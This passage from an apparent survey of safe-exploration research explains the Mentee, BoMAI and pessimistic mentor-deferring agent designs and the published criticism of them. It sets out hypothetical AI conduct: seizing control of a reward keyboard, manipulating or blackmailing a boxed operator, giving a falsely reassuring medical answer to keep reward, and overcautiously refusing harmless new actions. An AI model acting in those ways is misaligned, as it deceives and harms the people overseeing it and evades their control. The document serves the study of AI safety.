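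Even a perfectly informed agent can walk into a trap if its goal is short-sighted. Leike and colleagues point out that when an environment does not allow recovery, the optimal discounted policy may have regret that grows in proportion to time. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 must choose between a reward of 0.6 at every step forever and a reward of 1 for the next 100 steps followed by nothing. The second option has a normalized discounted value of 1 − 0.99^100, or about 0.634, compared with 0.6 for the first, so the optimal policy takes it. After a million steps, the agent has collected 100 points instead of 600,000. A better exploration strategy would not have prevented this loss, because the agent already knew the environment and did not explore.

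A designer can restrict the environments by excluding some hypotheses from the agent's class or by changing the world it acts in. Developers of driving agents use simulators, where a crash does no harm. Other methods allow only actions that will probably let the agent return to where it was. Cohen and Hutter compare this to raising children. Parents try to arrange a child's surroundings so that the child can break an arm but not a neck, while the child learns which unfamiliar things are too dangerous to investigate. Ebtekar and Cohen note that agents which pursue opportunities optimistically and avoid dangers pessimistically need additional modelling assumptions to tell opportunities from dangers in an unknown environment.

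These precautions can fail if those assumptions do not hold. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) tests trained agents, including some designed for safety and several that learn to return to a starting position, on tasks in which mistakes become progressively harder to undo. As reversibility decreases, every method without resets ends up in the trap, while agents that are regularly reset keep learning. The learned recovery routines work while errors are easy to reverse, but fail once the forces pulling the agent into the trap exceed what its motors can overcome. Using a version of the task with the same geometry but weaker forces, *REVERSAL-BENCH* argues that irreversibility, not the difficulty of the terrain, causes the collapse. None of these agents is asymptotically optimal, so the results do not test the theorem, but they suggest that a learned recovery routine is a poor substitute for an environment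 that allows recovery.

Outside knowledge may take the form of an action known to be safe. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Plaut (2025) observes that a capable mentor can be costly or impractical to provide at scale, and studies an agent that has no mentor but may abstain from acting. He still finds a tension between exploration and safety, and formalises it in two negative results. Assuming that the agent can safely abstain is also a strong assumption, because doing nothing is safe in some settings but dangerous in others, such as driving on a motorway.

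A person who knows the environment can supply more than one safe action. In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an agent learns from an advisor both its goal and how to explore safely, to avoid both traps and "Bayesian paranoia". If the advisor meets a strong condition, which does not require full optimality, and the agent's prior contains the truth, the agent obtains most of the available value in the limit of long-term planning. Ebtekar and Cohen hold that no agent can guarantee its own safety in fully general environments, so some external guidance is necessary. Cohen and Hutter agree and leave exploration to a mentor, so exploration is only as safe as the mentor's habits.

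## Mentee and BoMAI: leaving exploration to a human

In 2021, Cohen and colleagues proved that curiosity destroys or incapacitates an asymptotically optimal agent, and in the same paper they proposed a replacement called Mentee. Mentee plans like AIXI when it exploits, but a mentor chooses its actions when it explores. A related agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), also leaves exploration to a mentor, but it runs in a sealed room so that it has nothing to gain from power over the outside world.

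### When Mentee calls its mentor

Mentee maintains the usual weighting of computable environments and a second weighting of the policies that the mentor might be following. It updates the second only on steps where the mentor acts. Both priors have finite entropy, and they must include the true environment and the mentor's actual policy, respectively.

At each step, Mentee considers handing over to the mentor for m steps, for every length m, and computes how much it would expect to learn about the environment and the mentor together. Like Inq, it counts stretches that start now and stretches that could have started up to m − 1 steps ago. It then defers with probability

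P(defer) = Σ 1/(m²(m + 1)) × min( 1, (η/m) × expected information gain )

The sum runs over all lengths and starting points, and the designer chooses the constant η. The weights add up to 1 once the agent's history is long enough, so if the expected information from every stretch were high enough, the mentor would act at every step.

Inq searches for the plan that would teach it the most, whereas Mentee decides whether to defer to the mentor based only on what it would learn from the actions the mentor is likely to take. If the mentor would never type codes into a locked door, not knowing what the codes do gives Mentee no reason to defer.

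Suppose Mentee is at the lever with p = 0.5 and assigns equal probability to the mentor never pulling it and pulling it at once. One step of mentorship would provide 1 bit of information by revealing the mentor's policy. Half the time it would provide another bit by revealing what the lever does, so the expected gain is 1.5 bits. With η = 1, Mentee defers to him on the first step with probability of about 59 per cent. If the mentor leaves the lever alone, Mentee has nothing more to learn from him, and its probability of calling him gradually falls. It then leaves the lever alone too, because 0.5 is less than 0.6.

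### What the guarantee promises

Cohen and colleagues prove that if Mentee has a bounded horizon, its probability of deferring to the mentor approaches zero. They also prove that the value of its policy is, in the limit, at least as high as the mentor's.

The calls fade, like Inq's exploration, because the agent has only a finite amount of information to gain. Once they have faded, the mentor has little left to teach, so Mentee can accurately predict what would happen if he took over. It also learns to predict the results of its own policy, as Bayesian agents generally do. If its own policy kept earning less than the mentor's would, Mentee would notice and switch.

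An agent that always deferred to the mentor would trivially match his performance, but it would take up all his time and could never outperform him.

This guarantee is much weaker than asymptotic optimality. If the lever is good and the mentor never touches it, Mentee receives 0.6 forever, 0.4 below the best available value, and still meets the guarantee. The weaker guarantee also protects Mentee because, unlike an asymptotically optimal agent, it can ignore an action its mentor never takes. If the mentor knows the lever is good and pulls it, Mentee benefits even with p = 0.1, where AIXI would have stayed.

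Like the old standard, the new one measures value from the history already reached, so it has the same flaw. Suppose p is 0.7 and the lever is bad. Mentee pulls the lever as soon as it acts for itself, and there is about a 42 per cent chance that this happens on the first step. From then on it receives nothing, but the guarantee still holds because the mentor would also receive nothing in its place.

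Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they have made only the agent's exploration safe. Mentee may still generalise badly because of a mistaken prior and destroy itself while exploiting.

### What the mentor has to be

The theorems don't require the mentor to be skilled. For safety, the mentor must be someone who would not cause the outcomes the designers worry about, so Cohen and colleagues suggest a pilot for flying and a surgeon for surgery. An existing program could also be the mentor if the designers trust it to be safe, even if it performs poorly, and Mentee could learn to outperform it.

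Other designs keep the agent in charge and let a person block dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues consider this better when the person can recognise the danger, since it interferes less with the agent, but they doubt that people always can. A person may never carry out some disastrous sequence of actions because it is long and unfamiliar, yet still not recognise the danger when a machine begins it. Mentee avoids such a sequence while exploring, because the mentor would never carry it out. But nobody checks Mentee's actions when it exploits, so it could begin the sequence then.

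### A test in a maze with traps

Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee in the kind of 10 × 10 maze they had used for Inq, but each cell had a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random.

Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and its own mentor. The other three agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to its mentor on about 6.7 per cent of steps. These deferrals declined slowly, and when the mentor had led Mentee away from a dispenser, its approximate planner was slow to bring it back.

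The comparison favours Mentee because none of its rivals had an adviser who knew where the traps were. It also provides little evidence about the danger of exploiting. The agents' prior gave every cell an equal chance of being empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap. With a one-in-four chance of losing 30 points per step, an agent that maximised expected reward would also have avoided unknown cells, though it would probably never have reached a dispenser. The mentor mainly helped by showing Mentee where it could safely go. A harder test would give Mentee a prior that underestimates the risk of traps.

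### BoMAI's room

Mentee's guarantee concerns reward, which an agent can also obtain by seizing control of its source. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020) designed BoMAI to have no reason to do this. They wanted it to be an exception to Stephen Omohundro's thesis that an agent with almost any goal is likely to pursue power, because power makes most goals easier to achieve.

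BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It acts by displaying text on a screen. The operator reads the text, types a reply and enters a reward between 0 and 1. Each episode has a fixed number of steps. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and BoMAI receives 0 for all its remaining steps. The next episode begins only when an operator starts it.

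In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) sketch a room with a glass chamber inside two concrete boxes, separated by near-vacuums and surrounded by a cage that blocks radio signals. They think a large company could afford it.

The mentor is a different person from the operator. At the start of each episode, BoMAI decides whether to explore, with probability

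min( 1, η × expected information gain )

and if it does, the mentor writes all the text for that episode. Otherwise BoMAI picks the single most probable world-model, meaning the environment with the highest weight, and follows the plan that earns the most reward in this episode according to that model. AIXI would average over all the models and would also count later rewards.

Suppose an episode has 100 steps and BoMAI is earning 0.6 per step. Halfway through, it could persuade the operator to go outside and pull a lever that would raise its reward to 1 per step in every later episode. BoMAI has no reason to try, because it would lose the remaining 30 points when the door opened, and the later rewards don't count. An AIXI with γ = 0.99 that had to give up 50 steps of reward and then received 1 per step forever would go ahead, because it would value the plan at 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.605, and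 staying at 0.6.

### From the room to an unambitious agent

The room ensures that BoMAI cannot gain anything by influencing the outside world. But BoMAI must also believe this, and accurate predictions do not guarantee that it will.

In an example from Cohen and colleagues, BoMAI might take its reward to be either the number the operator enters or the number stored in a certain memory cell. As long as nobody tampers with the memory, both models predict the same rewards, so BoMAI can't tell from experience which is right. Under the second model, BoMAI could gain by tricking the operator into starting a process outside the room that later changes the cell.

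To favour the first model, they changed the prior. Every world-model is a machine with two working memories. During an episode it can use only a short tape of limited length. Between episodes it can use an unlimited tape, but it cannot output rewards then. If a model's rewards depend on what the operator does after leaving, it must compute those later events on the short tape before it outputs the reward. The prior multiplies a model's weight by a factor β below 1 for each cell of this tape. With β = 0.5, a model that needs 30 extra cells starts with about a billionth of the weight. The 2021 version also penalises the number of internal states in the machine, since doubling it is equivalent to adding a memory cell.

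The argument then rests on the Space Requirements Assumption, which is that any world-model that is not benign, but predicts accurately enough under the agent's own behaviour, needs more space than the true model. A world-model is benign if its rewards track something in the real world that doesn't depend on outside events caused by the agent's actions in the same episode.

From this, Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI is "probably asymptotically unambitious". Its chosen models eventually become accurate, and with a severe enough penalty they probably also use no more space than the true model. By the assumption, models that meet both conditions are benign. By making β small enough, the designer can bring the probability that BoMAI uses only benign models from some episode onward arbitrarily close to 1.

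The evidence for the assumption is thin. Cohen and colleagues found that across ten standard reinforcement learning tasks, the smallest successful neural networks tended to be wider for tasks with more variables. They present this as preliminary, and it shows only that larger tasks tend to need more memory. They have not tested whether a model of a room and its surroundings needs more memory than a model of the room alone.

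A small β also means that BoMAI needs more evidence before it adopts the true model, because it reduces that model's prior weight relative to cruder models that need less space. The theorem does not limit how long this takes. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI would be safe before then, because the mentor's episodes could quickly teach it that rewards stop when the door opens, well before it knew enough about the outside world to form elaborate plans.

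### Why BoMAI needs a human explorer

BoMAI's performance guarantee resembles Mentee's. In the long run, its expected reward per episode is at least the mentor's, and the mentor takes over ever more rarely. The expected sum of the squared exploration probabilities is at most

η × (entropy of the prior) / (prior weight of the true environment × prior weight of the mentor's policy)

Cohen and colleagues interpret this as a probability that falls faster than 1/√i, where i is the episode number. If the probability were exactly 1/√i, the mentor would take about 2,000 of the first million episodes. The bound is much looser. With an entropy of 20 bits, both weights at 1/1024 and η = 1, it allows about 2.1 billion episodes in which the probability exceeds 10 per cent. Designers can dismiss the mentor earlier if they are satisfied with the results, but they lose the guarantee of further improvement.

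Without an explorer, BoMAI might never discover a better policy than its own. Exploring at random would hardly help, because with 27 characters to choose from, the chance of typing a particular 100-character sentence is about 1 in 10¹⁴³. A human mentor can write sensible answers from the start.

In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, an online post inviting public review of a draft, Cohen (2019) explained that BoMAI eventually performs at least as well as the policy that explores for it, so a human explorer yields human-level performance. He had considered having the agent explore in a more sophisticated way itself, but found this unsafe because the agent would have to try killing everyone to check whether doing so was "a weird cheat code". He doubted that strong usefulness results were possible without the explorer.

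BoMAI is guaranteed to perform at least at human level, but Cohen and colleagues expect it to do far better, because people don't learn everything they could from what they observe. Given enough medical data, it might propose cancer treatments its mentor could never have thought of. This expectation is reasonable for an agent with unlimited computing power, but Cohen and colleagues have not proved it.

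### The public review

Cohen offered prizes for comments on the draft. The draft's prior penalised computing time instead of memory, and he replaced that prior in 2020, partly because of the criticism. Some of the objections also apply to the published design.

Wei Dai objected to the draft's description of the agent as "benign", because BoMAI would still manipulate the operator's mind if that earned the maximum reward. It might persuade him of a world view that implied he should be generous to it, and he might spread that view after leaving. BoMAI would not be aiming for this side effect, but a persuasive enough bad idea could do lasting damage.

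Cohen answered that harmful surprises are much less likely when nothing is optimising for them, though he agreed that nobody could rule them out. The room has to have some effect on the world, or the agent would be useless. He suggested adding a second person who could end the episode if the operator seemed to be under the agent's influence, and improving the arrangement after each failure. Dai replied that repeated attempts would make it more likely that someone eventually discovered a catastrophic form of manipulation. They didn't settle the point, but Cohen adopted the narrower word "unambitious".

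The published papers also consider whether BoMAI could blackmail the operator by threatening to cause damage outside unless he gave it a high reward. Cohen and colleagues argue that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, so he could make the threat empty by doing nothing after he left. This works if he recognises the threat and doesn't give in to it.

**Answers that only look good.** Paul Christiano pointed out that BoMAI produces answers that look good to a human but may not be good. He expected anyone relying on it to fall behind people with less restricted AI advisers. Dai gave an example in which the operator describes his symptoms and asks whether he needs emergency treatment. If the true answer is yes, BoMAI will say no, because the operator would leave if told yes and BoMAI would lose the rest of its reward. Dai later suggested giving a single reward for the whole episode,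 which would remove the incentive to keep the operator in the room.

Cohen's general reply was that bad answers are not catastrophic, so people can learn from them. A cancer researcher could test a proposal outside the room, find out why it failed and return as a better judge. The researcher could also ask BoMAI in the next episode for the best argument against its own proposal. Dai objected that this counter-argument would be just as optimised to sound convincing, so the researcher would need a counter-argument to that one too, and the number of possible exchanges would grow exponentially. Cohen agreed. One later variant puts two competing agents in the room to criticise each other, which helps only if a false argument is harder to defend than to expose.

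Dai won the largest prize, 120 dollars, for an objection about the prior. A short program can describe a whole universe, and intelligent beings might evolve in it. If those beings worked out that an agent like BoMAI was using their universe as a model, they could predict the agent's observations accurately until it relied on them, and then give false predictions that served their own ends.

The draft's time penalty was supposed to make such models too slow to compete. Christiano showed that the penalty did not cover the work of writing the model's description, so a program could calculate its predictions in advance and store them in a table. The penalty would then have no effect for an unimaginably large number of episodes. Cohen conceded the point. He put the chance at perhaps one in five that simulated beings would dominate at some finite time, which he called very high for practical purposes.

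He still saw an advantage in using a single world-model. In a mixture, many such models could work together, and he thought a fiftieth of the total weight might be enough for them to take over. When BoMAI uses only the most probable model, one of them would have to be more probable than every honest model. The reviewer who had pressed him on this expected the simplest accurate model to contain such beings anyway, and the two agreed that their intuitions differed.

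The 2020 prior removes the loophole in the time penalty, but it doesn't rule out simulated outsiders by itself. If they give false predictions about actions BoMAI takes, their model loses weight once the predictions fail, though they may already have done damage. If they lie only about actions BoMAI hasn't taken, experience may never expose the lies, and the design depends on the Space Requirements Assumption to exclude the outsiders.

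Christiano also thought safety in the limit was easier to prove than the draft suggested, provided nothing irreversible happens first. A model that keeps making wrong predictions about the agent's actual behaviour loses weight, so its mistakes must eventually stop. Cohen replied that he had wanted a proof in which the agent becomes safe without first having to try dangerous plans. The published proof achieves this, but its guarantee still begins only after some unknown episode.

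### The mentor's caution and the mentor's reach

In both designs, exploration is as safe as the mentor. A bolder mentor can raise the guaranteed performance, but he can also cause accidents himself. A mentor who pulls a lever with p = 0.7 takes the same gamble as AIXI, whereas one who never pulls gets 0.6 every time. The designers choose between these outcomes by choosing the mentor. This control does not depend on the agent's prior, but it covers only the steps or episodes in which the mentor acts.

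Mentee and BoMAI are certain to learn only what follows from actions their mentor takes, so they may never discover a valuable option that the mentor doesn't try. An agent can outperform its mentor by inferring what untried actions would do, as BoMAI might in cancer research, but it then has to act on predictions that the mentor has never tested. The freedom to do so also lets Mentee pull a bad lever.

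Mentee doesn't learn caution from the mentor either, because it treats its beliefs about the mentor and its beliefs about the environment as independent. With p = 0.7, it can watch the mentor leave a lever alone a hundred times and still assign probability 0.7 to the lever being good, whereas a new worker who saw an experienced colleague avoid it every day would suspect that something was wrong with it. By then Mentee can predict what the mentor will do, so it has almost no reason to call him before it pulls the lever. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent also defers when its own prospects look bad under a plausible model.

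## The pessimistic agent that defers to a mentor

Mentee pulls a lever with p = 0.7 because it acts on its average prediction, but Cohen and Hutter's 2020 agent judges each plan by its worst plausible outcome. It defers to a mentor when the mentor might do much better. This pessimism makes it avoid new situations, which Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic agent seeks out.

### The worst case over the plausible models

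A pessimist that considered every computable environment could not choose between plans, because every plan would have a worst-case value of 0. According to Cohen and Hutter, Chris Gaskett found in 2003 that planning for the very worst case did more harm than good even in much simpler settings. Later methods allow only for small errors in the agent's model. They assume that the agent already knows roughly what every action does in every state, which it could learn only by entering the failure states it is supposed to avoid.

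Cohen and Hutter's agent ignores the least plausible models. At each step, it does the following:

1. Rank the world-models by their current weight.
2. Keep models from the top of the ranking until their total weight exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses.
3. Find the policy with the best worst case over the kept models, and take its next action unless the mentor takes over.

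If M_β is the set of kept models, this policy is

π^β = argmax over π of ( min over ν in M_β of V(π, ν) )

Sunehag and Hutter's filter against disastrous actions required somebody to decide which dangers were far-fetched. For the pessimistic agent, the weights determine this once the designer has chosen β.

Suppose the agent is at the lever with p = 0.7 and β = 0.6. The good-lever model has a weight of 0.7, which exceeds β, so the agent keeps only that model. In that model, pulling is worth 1 and staying is worth 0.6, so the agent pulls. With β = 0.9, a weight of 0.7 is not enough, so the agent also keeps the bad-lever model. In the worst case, pulling is now worth 0 and staying is still worth 0.6, so the agent stays.

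In general, this agent pulls only if p is above both β and 0.5. The reward for staying doesn't matter, as long as it lies strictly between 0 and 1. With β = 0.9, the agent would stay for a reward of 0.01, while AIXI would pull for anything below 0.7. With β = 0.6, the agent would pull even if the reward for staying were 0.95, because it ignores the possibility that the lever is bad. AIXI would take that 30 per cent risk into account and stay. "Pessimistic" is therefore a misleading name when β is low.

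A designer who wants the agent to pull the lever has to give it evidence that the lever is good, because reducing the reward for staying won't work. Suppose the lever carries a label that is nine times as likely on a good lever as on a bad one. Reading the label raises p from 0.7 to about 0.955. With β = 0.9, the agent drops the bad-lever model and pulls the lever, but with β = 0.96 it stays.

### When the agent calls its mentor

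Because a pessimist avoids new situations, it needs someone else to show it what is worth doing. Like Mentee, the agent keeps a second set of weights over the mentor's possible policies. To decide whether to defer, it draws one world-model and one mentor policy at random, according to their weights, and computes two values:

- X, the value of the drawn mentor policy in the drawn world-model
- Y, the worst-case value of its own best policy over the kept models.

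It also draws a positive random number Z, for instance uniformly between 0 and 2. It defers if

X > Y + Z, or if Y = 0

Z must have some chance of being arbitrarily small, so that the agent sometimes calls the mentor even when the mentor's advantage is slight. Z must also have some chance of exceeding 1. No value exceeds 1, so the agent acts for itself whenever Z exceeds 1 and Y is above 0.

Suppose the agent stands at the lever with p = 0.7 and β = 0.9, and thinks the mentor is equally likely to always leave the lever alone or to pull it at the first opportunity. Y is 0.6. X can exceed Y only if the agent samples both the pulling policy and the good lever, which happens with probability 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. X is then 1, and the agent defers if Z is below 0.4, which has probability 0.2. The agent therefore defers with probability 0.07 at each step, and has about a 90 per cent chance of deferring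 at least once within 32 steps. If the mentor then leaves the lever alone, the agent rules out the pulling policy and stays without deferring again. With β = 0.6, Y is 1 and X cannot exceed it, so the agent pulls the lever at the first step without deferring.

The condition Y = 0 covers cases where every plan has a disastrous worst case. Suppose the agent gives a weight of 0.05 to a third model, in which all rewards stop now whatever anyone does, and divides the other 0.95 between the good-lever and bad-lever models in the same proportion as before. With β = 0.9, it ignores the third model. With β = 0.96, it keeps all three, finds that even staying could yield no reward, and defers to the mentor. If the mentor stays and receives 0.6, the third model's weight falls to 0. The agent then keeps only the two lever models and stays without deferring.

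For this to work, Cohen and Hutter assume that the designers always give rewards above some fixed positive minimum, while the agent's models still allow for a reward of 0. Otherwise the agent might keep deferring to the mentor forever. Without this assumption, the performance results would no longer hold, but the agent's safety doesn't depend on it.

### Matching the mentor

For every β below 1, Cohen and Hutter prove with probability 1 that

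lim inf [ V(π^β, μ) − V(π^m, μ) ] ≥ 0 and P(defer) → 0

where μ is the true environment and π^m is the mentor's policy. In words, the agent's own policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, up to a margin that shrinks to zero, and it calls him with a probability that also shrinks to zero. The agent's models must include the true environment, and its candidate policies must include the mentor's. Nothing requires the environment to be ergodic or the mentor to be skilled.

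In the first step of the proof, each model either comes to agree with the truth about the results of the agent's behaviour or loses its weight. Eventually all the kept models accurately predict the reward from the agent's own policy, so the policy's worst-case value is close to its true value.

Suppose that the mentor's policy stayed better by 0.05. The weights of the true environment and the true mentor policy never approach zero, so the agent would keep sampling the two together, and Z would sometimes be small enough for it to call the mentor. For any number k, it would have some lasting chance of calling him k times in a row, so its kept models would become accurate about the next k steps under the mentor's policy as well. If his advantage fell within those steps, the agent would already be following a plan at least as good, so the advantage would have to lie more than k steps ahead for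 every k. But with γ = 0.99, rewards from 299 steps ahead onward carry less than 0.05 of the total weight, which is too little to account for an advantage of 0.05.

In a review on the Alignment Forum, an online venue for AI safety research, Rohin Shah writes that Cohen and Hutter's agent calls its mentor finitely many times. The theorem establishes only that the probability of a call shrinks to zero. An agent that called with probability 1/t at step t would meet this condition and still keep calling forever. Only the calls caused by Y = 0 are certain to end.

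In one small example, the agent provably outperforms its mentor. There are two actions: heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives 1/2. The mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin, so its average reward is 0.75. Whatever β is, the agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time. An observer tallying its actions would eventually be 99 per cent certain that they didn't come from a fair coin. Cohen and Hutter had wondered whether a very pessimistic agent would become indistinguishable from its mentor, and this example shows that it does not.

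The guarantee has the same flaw as Mentee's. It compares the agent with a mentor in the same position, so it still holds for an agent with β = 0.6 that has pulled a bad lever, because the mentor could do no better from there.

### How one suspicion blocks a new event

Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem covers this flaw when β is high enough. They define an event as a test that a program can apply to any history ending in an action, such as whether somebody has just pulled a lever. The event is unprecedented if no earlier history has passed the test. The theorem concerns the moment when such an event would first happen.

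The agent's models must include every environment that a program can simulate within certain limits on time and memory, and the test for the event must fit within slightly tighter limits. For example, if the models may use any amount of time polynomial in the number of steps, the theorem covers every event that a program can check in polynomial time.

Let E be such an event, and let μ_E be a model that copies the true environment until E happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. In the lever example, if the lever is in fact good, μ_E is the model in which it is bad. The argument has four steps.

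1. The program for μ_E only has to run the true environment and apply the test at each step. This keeps it within the limits, so μ_E is among the agent's models and starts with a positive weight, w(μ_E).
2. Until E happens, μ_E and the truth make identical predictions, so experience cannot change the ratio of their weights.
3. The weight of the truth seldom falls far. Its inverse behaves like the fortune of a gambler in a fair game, who has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever multiplying his stake by 100. With probability at least 1 − δ, the weight of the truth therefore stays above δ times its starting value, and so does the weight of μ_E.
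4. The models that the agent leaves out weigh less than 1 − β together. If μ_E weighs more than that, the agent has to keep it, and any action that would complete E has a worst case of 0. Either the agent has a plan with a better worst case and follows it, or it has none and defers.

The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is therefore at least

1 − (1 − β) / w(μ_E)

Cohen and Hutter write w(μ_E) as the prior weight of the true environment multiplied by a constant c_E for the event. For any δ > 0, the designer can choose β close enough to 1 to make the probability at least 1 − δ, and the guarantee holds for the agent's whole life. The event can still happen, but only on a step where the mentor chose the action.

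The required β can be very close to 1. Suppose the true environment has a prior weight of 1/1024 and the event takes another ten bits to describe, so that w(μ_E) is about one in a million. For a 99 per cent guarantee, β must be about 0.99999999. At β = 0.9 the formula gives a negative number, so there is no guarantee. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a long time first and using the resulting weights as the new prior. If this raised the weight of the true environment to 1/2, a β of about 0.999995 would be enough. Observation cannot reduce the ten bits for the event, because of the second step in the argument.

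### Why nobody has to list the bad events

With a dogmatic prior, the designer had to write the test for harm by hand. The pessimistic agent's models already include every test within the limits, and for each test there is a model in which an event that meets it leads to disaster. The agent therefore avoids events that its designers never thought of or would not recognise in time.

A single β also covers all sufficiently simple events at once, because chance enters the argument only through how far the weight on the true environment falls. If that weight stays high enough to protect against one event, it protects against every other event whose description adds no more bits.

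When Cohen presented his and Hutter's design on the forum, he picked the event "Everyone is probably about to be dead" and wrote that designers need to know only an upper limit on its computational complexity. That limit is enough to choose the models. To choose β, designers also need a lower limit on w(μ_E), so they have to guess how long a program for the event would be, which is still much easier than writing the program.

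The theorem has two corollaries. First, if a program within the limits can check which actions the mentor would never take, the probability that the agent ever takes one of them goes to 0 as β approaches 1. For a human mentor, such a program would have to work out what a particular person might do, so the agent's models would need to be very rich. Second, with the same probability as in the theorem, the agent does not value an unprecedented event as a means to reward, because in at least one of the models it keeps, everything after the event has zero value.

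Seizing control of the reward could be such an event, but Cohen and Hutter also offer a more direct, informal argument about it. Suppose operators in Oxford type the agent's reward on a keyboard. In one model the reward depends on how satisfied they are, and in another it is whatever arrives from the keyboard. The keyboard model has a weight of 0.8, the satisfaction model has 0.2, and honest work earns 0.7 per step. Taking over the keyboard would earn 1 per step under the keyboard model and 0 under the satisfaction model. AIXI values the takeover at 0.8 and goes ahead. A pessimistic agent with β = 0.9 keeps both models, finds that the takeover's worst case is 0, and continues working.

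BoMAI's designers had to ensure that its most probable model was benign, whereas the pessimistic agent only needs a benign model among those it keeps. Cohen expects a much lower β to be enough for this than the theorem requires. But he and Hutter warn against relying on this argument, because a pessimist should hold reassuring arguments to a higher standard of rigour than worrying ones.

### The cost of refusing everything new

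The mathematics of μ_E also applies to harmless events. If nobody has ever opened a certain window, there is a model in which opening it ends all reward. An event can also be a date. "Step one million has arrived" takes few bits to describe, and if the corresponding model has enough weight, the agent defers to its mentor at that step. The mentor's next positive reward then rules out the model. With β = 0.99999999, any model with more than a hundred-millionth of the total weight can block a plan.

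Whether such an agent would be useful is an open question. If it only copied its mentor, an imitation learner would do as well. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that the agent would do better. Roughly, an agent with β = 0.99 should act on any regularity that a reasonable observer could infer with more than 99 per cent confidence. They tentatively think that people very often miss such patterns. The argument is plausible for β = 0.99 but much weaker for β = 0.99999999, since few useful patterns are that certain.

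When Cohen introduced the agent he designed with Hutter, he wrote that he did not know how useful it would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to be confident in its safety. With a higher β, the agent needs more observations before it starts to act and is less likely to surpass its mentor. Designers cannot calculate when β is high enough, because the bound depends on the weight of the true environment and on the length of a program that nobody has written. They could not find a safe value by trial and error either, because trying a value that is too low might cause the catastrophe they want to prevent.

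In his review of Cohen and Hutter, Shah suggests that a safe agent might always defer to its mentor. The theorem rules this out for any β below 1, but it sets no limit on how long the agent keeps asking, so the difference may not matter in practice. Shah compares pessimism to impact measures, which penalise an agent for changing the world too much. He doubts that either method, since it ignores what people value, can prevent every catastrophe and still be useful enough to replace other AI techniques. He also thinks it is underrated that avoiding the worst outcomes may only require AI systems not to do drastic things in new situations.

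*Safety cases for Pessimism*, a later online post, calls an overcautious agent a "graceful failure". This is fair for a single agent whose mentor is available, since the mentor can do the work instead. It is less convincing when people can switch to a bolder agent. The post suggests limiting pessimism to selected questions. With enough examples of truths and lies, for instance, an agent could assume the worst about whether it is lying but stay neutral about far-fetched possibilities, such as God hating people who take ferries on Tuesdays. This would make the agent easier to use, but the designers would again have to name the dangers they care about.

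### Events that slip past the theorem

Deferring to a mentor may not prevent delayed harm. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 receives a reward of 0.6 per step and could start an irreversible process that gives 0.7 per step until it causes an explosion. In the model where the explosion ends all reward, the agent still receives the reward before it. If the explosion comes 194 or more steps later, the worst-case value of starting the process is above 0.6, so this model alone won't stop the agent from starting it. Just before the explosion, every action has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent defers to its mentor. The theorem still holds because the mentor chose the last action, but by then he could not prevent the explosion.

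In his post on Cohen and Hutter's agent, Cohen answers that "taking an action that will probably cause an explosion later" is itself an event, which happens as soon as the agent acts. If the agent keeps the model in which this event is fatal, it never starts the process. But the test for this event has to predict the explosion from the action, so it may need more computing time than the agent's models allow. It may also need a longer program, which would require a higher β.

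The coin example shows a related gap. If the mentor made every choice, the observer would probably never conclude from the tally of heads and tails that the coin was biased. If the agent makes most of the choices, the observer certainly will. When β is very high, the theorem implies that the agent's own choice is unlikely to complete the evidence, so in nearly every case the mentor's toss must complete it, after the agent has brought the tally close to that point. Anyone who trusts a mentor never to cause an accident must therefore also trust him in the unfamiliar situations into which the agent may lead him.

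The mentor can also remove the protection by setting a precedent. If a pilot once flies through a thunderstorm in an emergency and the next reward is positive, the weight of the model in which flying through a thunderstorm ends all reward drops to 0, and the theorem no longer applies to that event. Flying through a second thunderstorm is still unprecedented, as is doing so with passengers on board, but these events take more bits to describe, so a β that was just high enough for the first storm does not cover them.

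### From the definition to a working program

Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm that approximates the agent to within any chosen margin, but it searches through every possible future up to the horizon. With γ = 0.99, a margin of 0.01, two actions and two possible percepts, there are 4⁴⁵⁹ futures, or about 10²⁷⁶. Finding the kept models also takes a lot of computation, because the agent has to calculate the weights of a great many programs precisely enough to rank them. They say that the agent is tractable only with very simple models, and they offer it as a pattern for approximations.

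On the forum, Cohen imagined replacing the minimum over models with an adversary that searches for a simple model which fits the past but makes the agent's plan look bad. *Safety cases for Pessimism* develops this idea into a training method. The adversary learns a world-model that gives the agent low rewards but still explains the data almost as well as the best model does. The agent trains inside this world-model, where it can try a new kind of lie and be punished for it without deceiving anyone. Cohen also feared that people might never find an approximation that preserves the safety results. The ideal agent considers every model, but a real adversary may miss the one that would have revealed a danger.

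Cohen's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* (2023), restates the safety result and describes it as unprecedented in the literature. It also names a practical obstacle, the need for efficient ways to measure a pessimistic agent's uncertainty. Cohen worked on this for Gaussian processes, a standard statistical method that attaches a margin of error to each prediction. The basic method's computing time grows with the cube of the number of data points, and he developed a version in which it grows only slightly faster than the number itself. For a million data points, this reduces the number of operations from roughly 10¹⁸ to roughly 20 million. The improvement speeds up one useful component but leaves the search over plans and programs as hard as before.

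Cohen and Hutter would have liked to bound how fast their agent catches up with its mentor, but they knew of no such bound for any agent in general environments, apart from bounds on how well an agent predicts the results of its own behaviour. Ebtekar and Cohen later judged the 2020 agent needlessly complicated, both in how it decides to call the mentor and in how it becomes pessimistic. They also point out that it learns from only one mentor and that its safety bound weakens as the true environment becomes more complex. Their own agent drops the minimum over models and instead becomes cautious by widening the range of rewards it considers possible.

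## Golden Handcuffs: pessimism through the reward range

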